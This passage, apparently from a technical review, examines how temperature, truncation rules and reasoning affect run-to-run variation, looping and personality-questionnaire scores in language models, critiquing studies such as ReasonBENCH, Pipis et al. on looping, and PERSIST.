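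H = H_b(s) + s · H_scaffold + (1 − s) · H_content

The first term, H_b(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s), is the uncertainty about whether a connecting word comes next. The second is the uncertainty about which connecting word it is, and the third is the uncertainty about the content.

For example, a connecting word might be 50% likely at one position, with four equally probable options and a content entropy of 0.1. The total entropy is then 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.05 = 1.43. At a second position, where no connecting word is possible and the content entropy is 1.3, the total is 1.3. Ordinary entropy ranks the first position higher, although the content is much less certain at the second. Papamichalis and Ruane give their own example, in which the top-ranked position has 16 times less uncertainty about content.

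They applied the formula to 13 released models with at most 3 billion parameters each. The scaffold accounted for 26% to 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy in models trained on mathematical text or on DeepSeek-R1's output, compared with at most 3% in older models such as GPT-2. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output wrote its own solutions to school mathematics problems, 62% of its average entropy concerned content.

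Papamichalis and Ruane found that connecting words such as "however" and "thus" also affect what follows. In the same model, knowing which connecting word appeared removed 0.81 nats of uncertainty about the next content token, more than the 0.69 nats in a fair coin toss. The measurement doesn't extend to the final answer, and it depends on which words the researchers counted as connecting words.

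*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several studies that use entropy to shorten traces and finds no consensus on what entropy captures. Some studies treat high-entropy tokens as the substance of the reasoning, while another discarded them and improved accuracy. Here, a high-entropy token is best treated as a point where two runs may well diverge, and only further runs can show whether the divergence matters.

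### How ReasonBENCH measures instability

A benchmark score combines the effects of all these choices. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, repeated whole evaluations up to 30 times without changing anything and recorded how much the scores and costs varied. They used six tasks:

- Game of 24, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24 (100 puzzles)
- SciBench, university-level science problems (109)
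- HumanEval, short programming exercises (100)
- HotpotQA, questions that need facts from several documents (100)
- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from many fields (50)
- Shakespearean sonnets with three compulsory words (50)

The first half of the study compared ten reasoning strategies on one model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 Nano. The simplest strategies prompt the model for a direct answer or a chain of thought. Self-consistency samples several chains and takes a vote. ReAct alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. Tree of Thoughts explores several partial solutions and uses scores to choose which to pursue, and Fleet of Agents runs many partial solutions in parallel and keeps the promising ones. The second half of the study prompted 12 reasoning models directly, including DeepSeek R1, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

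They measure instability in two ways. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they first convert each score x on benchmark b into a standard score, z = (x − μ_b) / σ_b, where μ_b and σ_b are the mean and standard deviation of all scores on that benchmark. Run Noise is the variance of a system's standard scores across repeated runs of one benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. Global Noise is the variance of all the system's standard scores together, so it is high for a system that does well on some tasks and badly on others. Only Run Noise measures run-to-run variation as this reference uses the term.

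The main tables may show Run Noise in hundredths. By these definitions, Run Noise should not noticeably exceed Global Noise, because the variance of all the scores includes the variance within each benchmark. In the main tables, however, it is larger for every strategy and model. An appendix gives much smaller values, with a spread across models of about 0.03, compared with more than 3 based on the table. The order of the systems is probably still informative.

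Scores overlapped enough to make single runs misleading. On HotpotQA, ReAct outscored Fleet of Agents in 77% of paired runs, so ReAct would fail to come out ahead in about a quarter of single-run comparisons. Similarly, o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs.

Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance in the results for individual questions among several factors. Differences between tasks, systems and questions, together with the number of tokens used, explained about three quarters of it. Repetition accounted for only 1.2% in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models, but those shares only cover variation in how well a run goes as a whole. If the answer to a question flips between right and wrong from one run to the next, independently of the other questions, that variation is part of the remaining quarter, which they describe as unexplained.

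### Eliminating causes one by one

Potatmitis and colleagues changed four things, one at a time, to find where the variation comes from. They checked whether each change affected the average score or its spread.

| Suspected cause | What they changed | Average score | Spread between runs | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Temperature of 0, 0.35 or 0.7 | Marginal change | No change | Not sufficient |
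| Prompts and answer extraction | Clearer prompts, more tolerant software for reading answers | Improved | No change | Corrects bias only |
| Scoring of partial solutions | A perfect scorer on Game of 24 | Improved | Decreased | A source of variance |
| Reasoning effort | Settings from minimal to high | No consistent trend | No change | Does not help |

Changing how partial solutions are scored gave the clearest positive result. In search strategies, the model judges which partial solutions are worth pursuing, and a wrong judgement can discard the right one. In Game of 24, a program can calculate whether a partial solution can still reach 24. Replacing the model's judgement with this calculation raised scores and made runs more alike for all three search strategies tested.

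Using a larger model also helped. In all three pairs of OpenAI models compared, the "mini" version scored higher and varied less than the smaller "nano" version.

The effect of prompts on variation is less certain. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average for all ten strategies, from 0.11 to 0.31 for direct answers. Potatmitis and colleagues report that the confidence intervals stayed about the same width, but the intervals printed in the paper are wider for eight of the ten strategies. For direct answers, the width grew from 2 points to 6. This could be due to fewer runs in the new condition or a real increase in variation.

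One test of reasoning effort ran GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash ten times at each setting. More effort always used more tokens, but differences in score stayed within the ordinary variation between runs. Ten runs are enough to detect a large change in the average but not a moderate change in the spread. In a standard test comparing two sets of ten, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other for the difference to be significant. The results therefore show no dramatic gain in stability from extra effort, but they are compatible with a modest one, such as the slight fall in incoherence that Hägele and colleagues saw when they raised the reasoning budget.

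### How variation survived at temperature zero

ReasonBENCH reports that scores varied as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that the variance persists "even under fully deterministic token selection", but that description applies only to the rule for choosing a token, not to the whole system. They used GPT-4.1 Nano through OpenAI's online service, where they could not control the hardware or the other requests in the batch. On such a service, the token scores themselves can change slightly between runs, for the numerical reasons described in the previous section.

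Potamitis and colleagues list batching, other variation in the provider's infrastructure and randomness in the strategies themselves as possible causes of the variance, and leave it to future work to distinguish between them. In their table, they describe sampling as "not sufficient" to explain the variance. Elsewhere they claim more broadly that lowering the temperature doesn't reduce variance, but their experiment supports this only for the set-ups they tested.

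The test covered three strategies (Fleet of Agents, ReAct and Tree of Thoughts) on three tasks (Game of 24, SciBench and sonnets). Two of the nine combinations had the same score on every run, because Fleet of Agents always succeeded at the sonnets and ReAct always failed at them, which leaves only seven set-ups.

Randomness in the search could explain some of the variation in those seven. Fleet of Agents randomly selects which partial solutions to copy and which to drop, and the model's temperature has no effect on that randomness. Tree of Thoughts makes many calls to the model, so a small change in one judgement can change everything after it. ReAct, by contrast, follows a single line of reasoning and, in its usual form, makes no random choices outside the model. The spread in its scores also persisted at temperature zero, so the online service is the most likely cause, at least for ReAct.

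The comparison of all ten strategies also gives little support to the idea that search is the main cause of the variation. Potatmitis and colleagues state that search amplifies Run Noise, but in their table the five lowest values belong to strategies that search among partial solutions or combine them, with Fleet of Agents the lowest. Some of these low values may be an artefact, since a strategy that always fails a task has no variation on it.

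Self-consistency had the highest Run Noise, even though it uses voting to cancel out random differences. It also scored lower than a single chain of thought, 0.23 against 0.28. With clearer prompts and better answer extraction, the two scored almost the same, 0.41 and 0.40, so faulty answer extraction probably contributed to the low score and perhaps to the noise.

Sampling may still add variation at 0.7 even when the spread is similar at both temperatures. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. On each of 80 questions, the model is either always right or always wrong, and on each of the other 20 it has an even chance of being right. The total score then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, whether sampling or rounding error determines the results on those 20 questions. Either may be enough by itself to cause this variation, in which case removing the other leaves the spread unchanged.

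The temperature comparison also included none of the 12 reasoning models, which matter most here. It tested GPT-4.1 Nano, which isn't a reasoning model, and the standard settings limited each reply to 200 or 300 tokens, or 800 for a sonnet. The highest temperature was 0.7, so the experiment can't show the effect of lowering it from 1. Each run produces one score for the whole benchmark, so two runs with the same score may differ in which questions the model succeeded on, how it reasoned and what tone it used.

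A cleaner test would use an open reasoning model on a researcher's own hardware, with batch-invariant software and fixed seeds for both the model and the search, so that every run at temperature zero would be identical. The researcher could then restore ordinary batching, random choices in the search and a higher temperature, separately and in combination, and measure how much variation each adds. Scoring the same runs for persona would show whether the same divergences change both the answer and the persona.

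## What happens to reasoning models when the temperature is lowered

A lower temperature makes repeated runs more alike, but it can also stop a reasoning model from finishing. At or near zero, many models start looping, repeating the same sentence or argument until they reach the token limit. A developer who lowers the temperature to steady a model's persona may therefore get no answer.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often reasoning models loop. They gave nine open models the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Responses could run to 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, and the table gives the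 rates at temperature 0.

| Model | Responses that looped at temperature zero |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Looping became rarer as the temperature rose and had largely disappeared at the higher settings. Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. The OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning that developers trained them as "students" on text written by this "teacher" model, but the smaller student looped more than seven times as often as its teacher.

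The rates depend on the definition. If ten repeats of a 10-gram were enough, QwQ-32B's rate would rise from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model needed several times. Requiring 60 repeats of a 30-gram would cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's rate from 37% to 22%.

Most models looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 and compared the hardest third with the easiest third. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped most on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence announcing that they would present it.

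### Why a model repeats itself

A student model that copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in the student's learning, and they examined two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B to see how such errors lead to loops.

In the first problem, twelve letters are paired into two-letter words, and the model must find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly but then kept restating that the letters within each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the trace just before the final loop and generated five greedy continuations from each model. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. The teacher's continuations came in two versions, presumably because of rounding errors,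 and only one version reached the right answer.

They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and had GPT-5 check them for an idea that would advance the solution. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 found such an idea in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 8 and 32. Raising the temperature helped the student but still left it far behind the teacher.

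In the second trace, the problem was a recurring error rather than a failure to move forward. While counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the model made a mistake, noticed a contradiction and started again, then repeated the mistake several more times.

### Two kinds of error in a simple maze

Pipis and colleagues reproduced both patterns by training small transformers, with about 85 million parameters, on a maze. In the maze, a start point leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. The model receives a list of all the connections and writes a route one point at a time. In the first version, the training routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

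Every step is easy to learn except the choice at the junction. Suppose the model can't tell which of n paths is correct, and the training routes jump back with probability p. The best it can do is to spread the remaining probability evenly, so the options at the junction have these probabilities:

jump back: p  each path: (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, jumping back has a probability of 0.3 and each of the five forward paths has a probability of 0.14. Greedy decoding would therefore jump back on every visit, even though the training routes moved forward 70% of the time. Under the temperature formula given earlier, lowering T raises the chance of jumping back from 30% at T = 1 to 48% at T = 0.5 and 90% at T = 0.2.

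The trained model behaved much like this. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5% of mazes, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but accuracy rose only to about 20% because the model still had not learned which path to take.

Temperature helped more when the training routes sometimes explored a wrong path before returning. At a temperature of 1, a model trained on these routes reached the goal within the token limit 72% of the time. Its routes averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Shortening the paths made the choice at the junction easier to learn and almost eliminated looping.

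The second version made the junction easy. Each training route took one of the five paths at random, followed it to its end and went back to the start if the goal wasn't there. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the paths, but it slightly favoured one or two of them and tended to favour the same ones when it returned to the start. With greedy decoding, this small bias sent it down the same wrong path repeatedly, and it reached the goal only 44% of the time.

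Copying its earlier choices does not fully explain the model's bias. The second-ranked path, which greedy decoding never selects, was the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Every positive temperature tested raised accuracy to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the average route was about as long as a perfect learner's. Training on routes that favoured unvisited paths raised accuracy under greedy decoding to 100%.

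Once a loop starts, it can strengthen itself, as Holtzman and colleagues found with repeated phrases in GPT-2. In the first version of the maze, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training route in 1,000 with a pure loop. That was enough to make the probability of jumping back rise towards 100% as a loop continued. All these maze results come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers fixed a padding error and retrained the small models.

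### Whether a higher temperature solves the problem

Pipis and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature is a reasonable fix when the learning errors are small but a stopgap when they are large. In the first version of the maze, randomness broke the loops, but the model still could not choose the right path efficiently. In the second version, a little randomness was enough to fix the problem.

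The reasoning models tested seem to have at least some of the larger errors. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B. Length alone is weak evidence, since a small model may need more steps for other reasons. The letter-pairing problem is more direct evidence, because the student rarely found a useful idea even at a temperature of 1. For these models, a higher temperature mostly reduces looping without fixing its cause.

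Looping also complicates any test of whether a temperature of zero stabilises a persona. A trace that never ends produces no final answer to score. If researchers drop those cases, they compare the full set of prompts at the higher temperature with a smaller, probably easier set at zero. This selection bias is separate from any effect that temperature itself has on personality scores.

### Accuracy at temperatures from zero to one

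Breaking loops can improve accuracy. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models compressed from 16 bits per weight to 2. The models generated up to 32,000 tokens per problem, once with greedy decoding and once at a temperature of 0.6.

| Compressed model | Temperature | Accuracy | Responses with loops | Responses that hit the limit | Average length (tokens) |
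|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

The accuracies at 0.6 match the paper's results for MATH500. If these are MATH500 results, the larger model solved 22 more of the 500 problems at the higher temperature and looped on 54 fewer. Each setting was run only once, so the gain in accuracy could be partly chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop in looping. The smaller model was almost useless at both temperatures. Without compression, both models scored over 92% at 0.6.

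Stopping repetitive reasoning helped more than changing the temperature. Alimaskina and colleagues wrote software that stops generation when the same 20-gram appears at least four times within the last 1,024 tokens. If the model has already given an answer, the software returns it. Otherwise, the uncompressed model starts the problem again. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 73.2% and Qwen3-8B's from 17.2% to 74.2%, although the smaller model's gain depended heavily on the uncompressed version.

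Uncompressed models can lose accuracy at temperature zero too. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with up to 30 billion parameters on 123 recent competition mathematics problems. The models solved 42.4% of the problems at a temperature of 0.6 and 37.5% at 1, both with top-p at 0.95, but only 30.6% with greedy decoding. On a second set of problems, given to four small models, the corresponding scores were 57.2%, 57.1% and 42.1%. Across the two sets, 50% to 61% of the greedy traces ended in a loop.

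These results suggest that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 can be harmless or even helpful, but that lowering it to zero is risky for small models. Greedy decoding also removes random choice at the forking tokens, where Wang, Yu and colleagues found that a low temperature reduces accuracy the most.

Temperature had no clear effect on a larger commercial model, xAI's Grok-4.1. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested the model on 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They used two prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step work, and ran each with the model's reasoning mode on and off. They collected one response for each combination, or 156 responses per temperature.

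| Temperature | All responses correct (of 156) | Reasoning on (of 78) | Reasoning off (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 (31.4%) | 42 (53.8%) | 7 (9.0%) |
| 0.4 | 50 (32.1%) | 44 (56.4%) | 6 (7.7%) |
| 0.7 | 50 (32.1%) | 43 (55.1%) | 7 (9.0%) |
| 1.0 | 46 (29.5%) | 43 (55.1%) | 3 (3.8%) |

The scores at temperatures 0 and 0.4 differ by a single response, although Salah and Muneer describe moderate temperatures as the best overall. The drop between 0.7 and 1 comes entirely from the runs with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the scores stay within two responses of each other.

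They also report that the plain prompt works best at moderate temperatures and the step-by-step prompt at the extremes, but the largest gap between the prompts was three problems out of 39, which is too small to support a general rule. With reasoning on, accuracy barely changed across temperatures. This fits the finding that larger models loop less, but a test with 78 responses per temperature could miss a difference of several points.

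### How a flat average hides changes

Average accuracy can stay level as temperature varies, even while accuracy on individual questions changes a great deal. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

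Nearly all the questions followed one of two patterns. On some, every answer was right at temperature zero, and accuracy fell as the temperature rose. On others, every answer was wrong at zero, and accuracy rose up to some positive temperature and then fell. Without rounding effects, the chance of a correct answer at exactly zero can only be 0 or 1.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly at temperature zero. At 0.6, it might get each of those 60 right 90% of the time and each of the other 40 right 15% of the time. The expected score is 54 + 6 = 60, the same as at temperature zero. Greedy decoding makes the answers consistent, so the model gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong on every run.

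The difference matters when a user can try several times and check the results. In this example, ten attempts at temperature zero would solve none of the 40 failed questions, while ten independent attempts at 0.6 would have an 80% chance of solving each one. Orly and colleagues found that mixing temperatures across attempts could beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for some numbers of attempts. Choosing one temperature to suit the number of attempts recovered much of that advantage.

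### Above a temperature of one

A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common, but how much this harms the output depends on the truncation rule, which limits the tokens the software may choose from. Roush and colleagues compared one such rule, top-p, with several others on 29 open models. For each rule, the table shows how many tokens it typically kept when ten models wrote long texts, and how many of 100 real software issues a Qwen3.5-9B coding agent fixed.

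| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Median number kept, T = 1 → T = 2 | Issues fixed, T = 1 → T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | The smallest set covering 90% of the probability | 2 → about 90,000 | 36 → 0 |
| Top-k 50 | The 50 most likely | about 50 → about 50 | 37 → 0 |
| Top-H 0.4 | A set with at most 40% of the full entropy | 1 → 54 | 33 → 0 |
| Min-p 0.1 | Those at least 10% as likely as the top token | 1 → 14 | 35 → 16 |
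| P-less | Those at least as likely as two random draws are to match | 1 → 21 | 33 → 50 |
| Top-nσ 1 | Those scoring within one standard deviation of the top token | 1 → 1 | 36 → 51 |

The earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0 shows why top-p and top-nσ respond differently to temperature. Top-p at 0.9 drops the third token at T = 1. At T = 2, the first two hold only 83% of the probability, so top-p keeps all three. At T = 1, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.85, so top-nσ keeps tokens scoring at least 1.15, which are the first two. Doubling the temperature halves both the scores and their standard deviation, so top-nσ keeps the same two tokens.

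At T = 1, the choice of sampling rule made no significant difference to the coding agents. At T = 2, agents using top-p wrote commands that the software couldn't read and failed within a few steps. One stray character can break a command, and the model has many chances to produce one in a long task.

A further experiment supports the explanation that the extra tokens cause the damage. The researchers chose the permitted tokens at T = 1 and then applied the higher temperature. Min-p, P-less and Top-H kept their normal writing quality up to T = 3, but top-p recovered only partly because its set already includes many poor options at uncertain points. vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's library apply temperature before choosing the permitted tokens, while llama.cpp by default applies it afterwards, so the same settings can produce different results in different software.

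The effect also varies between models. For the coding agent based on Google's Gemma-4-31B, no sampling rule stood out at T = 1.5. The model's token probabilities stay concentrated at high temperatures, so even top-p usually kept only one token.

A strict truncation rule can also exclude rare tokens, without lowering the temperature, but a rule that is too strict comes close to greedy decoding. On the 123 mathematics problems, P-less scored 31.2% at a temperature of 0.6, about the same as greedy decoding, and 37.5% at 1.3. Top-nσ scored near 40% at every temperature tested. Across the two problem sets, 3% to 21% of Top-nσ traces looped.

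### Long texts still decline at a temperature of one

None of these truncation rules stopped long texts from getting worse. Roush and colleagues had ten models write fiction for 16,000 tokens with the end-of-text token disabled. One of the ten, GPT-OSS-120B, also scored passages from all of them from 1 to 10. A second judge from another model family, GLM-4.5-Air, ranked the combinations of rule and temperature in nearly the same order. At T = 1, openings scored about 5 and final passages about 2.5 under every truncation rule. With top-nσ, scores fell in almost the same way at T = 2.

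Most of these texts ended in loops. At T = 1, the rate was 95% to 100% under every truncation rule except top-k, where it was 56%. Penalizing repeated phrases cut the rate of word-for-word looping to between 27% and 38%, but the writing got no better, with quality scores changing by no more than 0.2 points.

Forcing a model to continue exaggerates the problem. When the researchers let the model stop and then asked it to carry on, the final passages at T = 1 scored between 3.8 and 4.5, and the looping rate with top-p sampling fell to 50%. Six newer models also looped less than the original ten, but they still looped in 56% to 81% of forced texts.

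Like persona drift, this is a systematic change as the text grows. It shows that sampling settings can have almost no effect on such a decline. However, the scores measure writing quality, so a character could remain consistent in a dull, repetitive story with low scores.

### How providers restricted the settings

Developers of open reasoning models usually recommend a temperature well above zero and leave the choice to the user. Companies that sell access to their models have increasingly fixed it. The main steps were:

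- **September 2024:** OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, with temperature and top-p fixed at 1.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek released the open model R1. Its documentation recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition, as Salah and Muneer note.
- **February 2025:** Anthropic added a reasoning mode to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Users could not change the temperature or prefill a reply while it was on. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer so that it has to continue from them.
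- **April to August 2025:** More open reasoning models followed. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gives the recommended temperatures as 0.6 for Qwen3-32B and 1 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.
- **November 2025:** Google advised developers to keep Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1, warning that lower values could cause looping or worse performance on difficult reasoning tasks.
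- **December 2025:** OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature setting only when the user had turned reasoning off.
- **2026:** Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rejected any change to temperature, top-p or top-k and did not accept prefilled replies.

Losing prefilling affects personas as well as formatting. Developers could once begin every reply with a few words in a character's voice, which made the model more likely to continue in that voice. If a model rejects both prefilling and temperature changes, outside researchers can't test directly whether either would keep a persona steadier.

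Developers using such models can still write a system prompt, require a particular output format and, on many models, set the reasoning effort. ReasonBENCH found that higher effort did not clearly reduce variation between runs. People who run open models themselves have far more control. They can set the temperature and truncation rule, choose the order in which the software applies them, fix the random seed, penalise repetition, and stop or edit a trace while the model is writing it.

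## Personality questionnaires given repeatedly to the same model

Psychologists often measure personality with questionnaires that ask people how strongly they agree with statements about themselves. Researchers give the same questionnaires to language models so that they can score a persona numerically and compare the scores across runs, temperatures and conversations.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected more than 2 million such answers to measure how much they vary. They presented their test suite, PERSIST, at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. One of its two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements about openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other, the Short Dark Triad, has 27 about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models received one statement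 at a time and had to reply with a single digit, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

The abstract describes 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, but the methods section lists 29 models, including two closed Claude models, and gives the largest known size as 671 billion. Six of the 29 were used only in the reasoning experiment, which leaves 23 for the comparisons of wording and conversation history.

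The main measure is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question, usually across 250 runs. Every run used a temperature of zero, except those in the reasoning experiment.

### Changing the order of the questions

At temperature zero, repeating an identical questionnaire should give the same answers, apart from the effects of rounding errors, so Tosato and colleagues put the questions in 250 random orders. The order matters only because earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation. For example, a statement about worrying might follow one about staying calm in one run and one about starting quarrels in another.

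The resulting spread measures sensitivity to context rather than run-to-run variation or persona drift. The paper reports how widely the answers vary, but not whether late answers lean in one direction. Because shuffling puts each question early in some runs and late in others, the same data could reveal drift if someone compared a question's average rating near the start of the questionnaire with its average near the end.

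Larger models varied less, but Tosato and colleagues report standard deviations above 0.3 even for models with over 400 billion parameters. If a model answers 4 in 90% of orders and 5 in the other 10%, the standard deviation is exactly 0.3. A model with an average of 0.3 could also vary much more on some questions, for example if 80% of the questions always got the same answer and each of the other 20% got 2 half the time and 5 half the time.

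Tosato and colleagues warn that rare answers two or three standard deviations from the mean could appear as sudden changes in behaviour, but this reasoning doesn't suit a five-point scale. In the 90/10 example, an answer of 5 is three standard deviations above the mean, yet it occurs in one run in ten and is only one step from the usual answer.

Some of the greater consistency of large models may come from their more extreme scores. They rated themselves higher on the desirable traits and lower on neuroticism and the dark ones, and scores near the end of a scale have less room to vary. For a mean of m on a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible standard deviation is

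√((m − 1)(5 − m))

This is 2.0 when the mean is 3 but only 0.87 when it is 4.8. Tosato and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

The researchers also tested 100 rewordings of each statement, written by a Qwen3 model and checked by two members of the team. Compared with shuffling alone, rewording made no significant difference to the spread of answers in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, but increased it in the four larger ones. The researchers also replaced statements about human feelings with ones suited to a chatbot, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but the answers varied about as much as those to the originals.

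### Conversation history and assigned personas

To measure the effect of conversation history, Tosato and colleagues asked the reworded questions either separately or in one continuous conversation. In the continuous conversation, the 19 smaller models varied much more and the four larger models varied less. One explanation is that a large model's earlier answers suggest the same character in every run, while a small model's early answers differ between runs and lead it towards different characters.

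The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for both groups. With only four models as data points, its test could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so the test must have counted individual questions as observations. The result is good evidence about those four models but weak evidence about large models in general.

Assigned personas also had mixed effects. The Buddhist monk and teacher personas varied less than the default assistant, although only the monk's reduction appears in the main text. An antisocial persona showed no significant difference, and a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia varied more.

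According to the abstract, "misaligned personas" vary significantly more than the assistant, but this was true only of the schizophrenia persona. The diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia include disorganised speech, so erratic answers may have been in character. The antisocial persona, which is closer to what safety researchers usually mean by misalignment, did not vary significantly more than the assistant. The results therefore give little support to the paper's suggestion that inconsistency could be a marker of misalignment.

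### Whether reasoning makes the answers less stable

For the reasoning experiment, Tosato and colleagues ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They also compared Qwen3 and Claude models with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. Answers varied more at each higher level of effort, and more with reasoning than without it.

According to the paper, both the reasoning models and the others used a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at zero. This result therefore can't be explained by one group using random sampling and the other greedy decoding. However, the figures can't be compared directly with those from the rest of the paper, which used a temperature of zero.

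The Claude results are less certain. Anthropic initially banned changing the temperature in reasoning mode. If that ban applied to the two Claude models in PERSIST, their reasoning runs can't have used a temperature of 0.6, though the paper doesn't mention an exception for them. Loops are unlikely to have distorted the results, since only 0.35% of runs in this experiment contained an unusable answer.

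Matching the temperatures still doesn't show where the extra variation comes from. Each run had both a different question order and new random draws, and the total variance of a rating X combines their effects:

Var(X) = Var(E[X | order]) + E[Var(X | order)]

The first term measures how much the typical answer changes from one order to another. The second measures how much answers vary when the order stays the same. At temperature zero, the second term almost disappears. At 0.6, both can contribute, and a single run per order gives only their sum. Reasoning might increase random variation, sensitivity to order, or both. Running each order several times would separate the two effects.

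Tosato and colleagues suggest that models write different justifications on different runs, which then lead to different ratings. They don't report comparing the traces, so this remains a hypothesis, but another of their results fits it. They define perplexity as one divided by the probability the model gave to its response. Reasoning lowered perplexity in the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, so these models assigned higher probabilities to their ratings even though the ratings varied more.

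Random sampling can produce this result, which Tosato and colleagues call a paradox. Suppose a model without reasoning answers 4 in 80% of runs and 5 in 20%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. With reasoning, 60% of the traces might support 4 and 40% might support 5, and the model would then almost always give the matching rating. The standard deviation rises to 0.49, yet the model appears nearly certain of its rating in every run because the uncertainty is now in the reasoning that precedes it.

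If this explanation is right, a lower temperature could help by making the traces more alike. PERSIST used only one temperature for this experiment, so it didn't test this. The increase with reasoning effort contrasts with ReasonBENCH, where more effort didn't clearly change the spread of benchmark scores. Many different traces can reach the same correct answer to a mathematics problem, but the question of whether a chatbot "tends to be quiet" has no correct answer, so different traces may more easily lead to different answers.

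### What temperature does to the average score

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou varied temperature but not reasoning. In 7,560 answers from six models, they found higher Neuroticism and lower Extraversion at lower temperatures. Temperature explained 35% of the variance in Neuroticism and 25% in Extraversion.

These figures show how closely the scores followed temperature, not how much they changed. The correlation of −0.59 for Neuroticism could reflect a change of a tenth of a point or a whole point. The models were also prompted to answer as if they were a human taking a personality test, so the scores may not describe their default assistant persona.

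The pull of high temperatures towards the middle of the scale can't easily explain both trends, because Neuroticism would have to start above the middle and Extraversion below it. Larger models in PERSIST scored low on Neuroticism, so this pull would raise their scores instead of lowering them.

A shift in the average means changing the temperature can change the persona from the first reply. A developer might design a calm character at a temperature of 1, then lower the temperature to make the character more consistent. If the trend held for that model, the character would be slightly more anxious in every conversation. This differs from persona drift because the change is present from the start and need not grow. To measure drift, researchers have to compare early and late answers at the same temperature.

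Testing whether temperature controls the variation caused by reasoning would require changing both in one experiment. Researchers could run the same model with reasoning on and off, at temperatures of 0.6 and 1, and repeat each question order several times. If reasoning adds variation mainly through random differences between traces, it should add less at the lower temperature. If it adds just as much, the cause is probably something else, such as greater sensitivity to question order.

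### Repeated calls with the same persona

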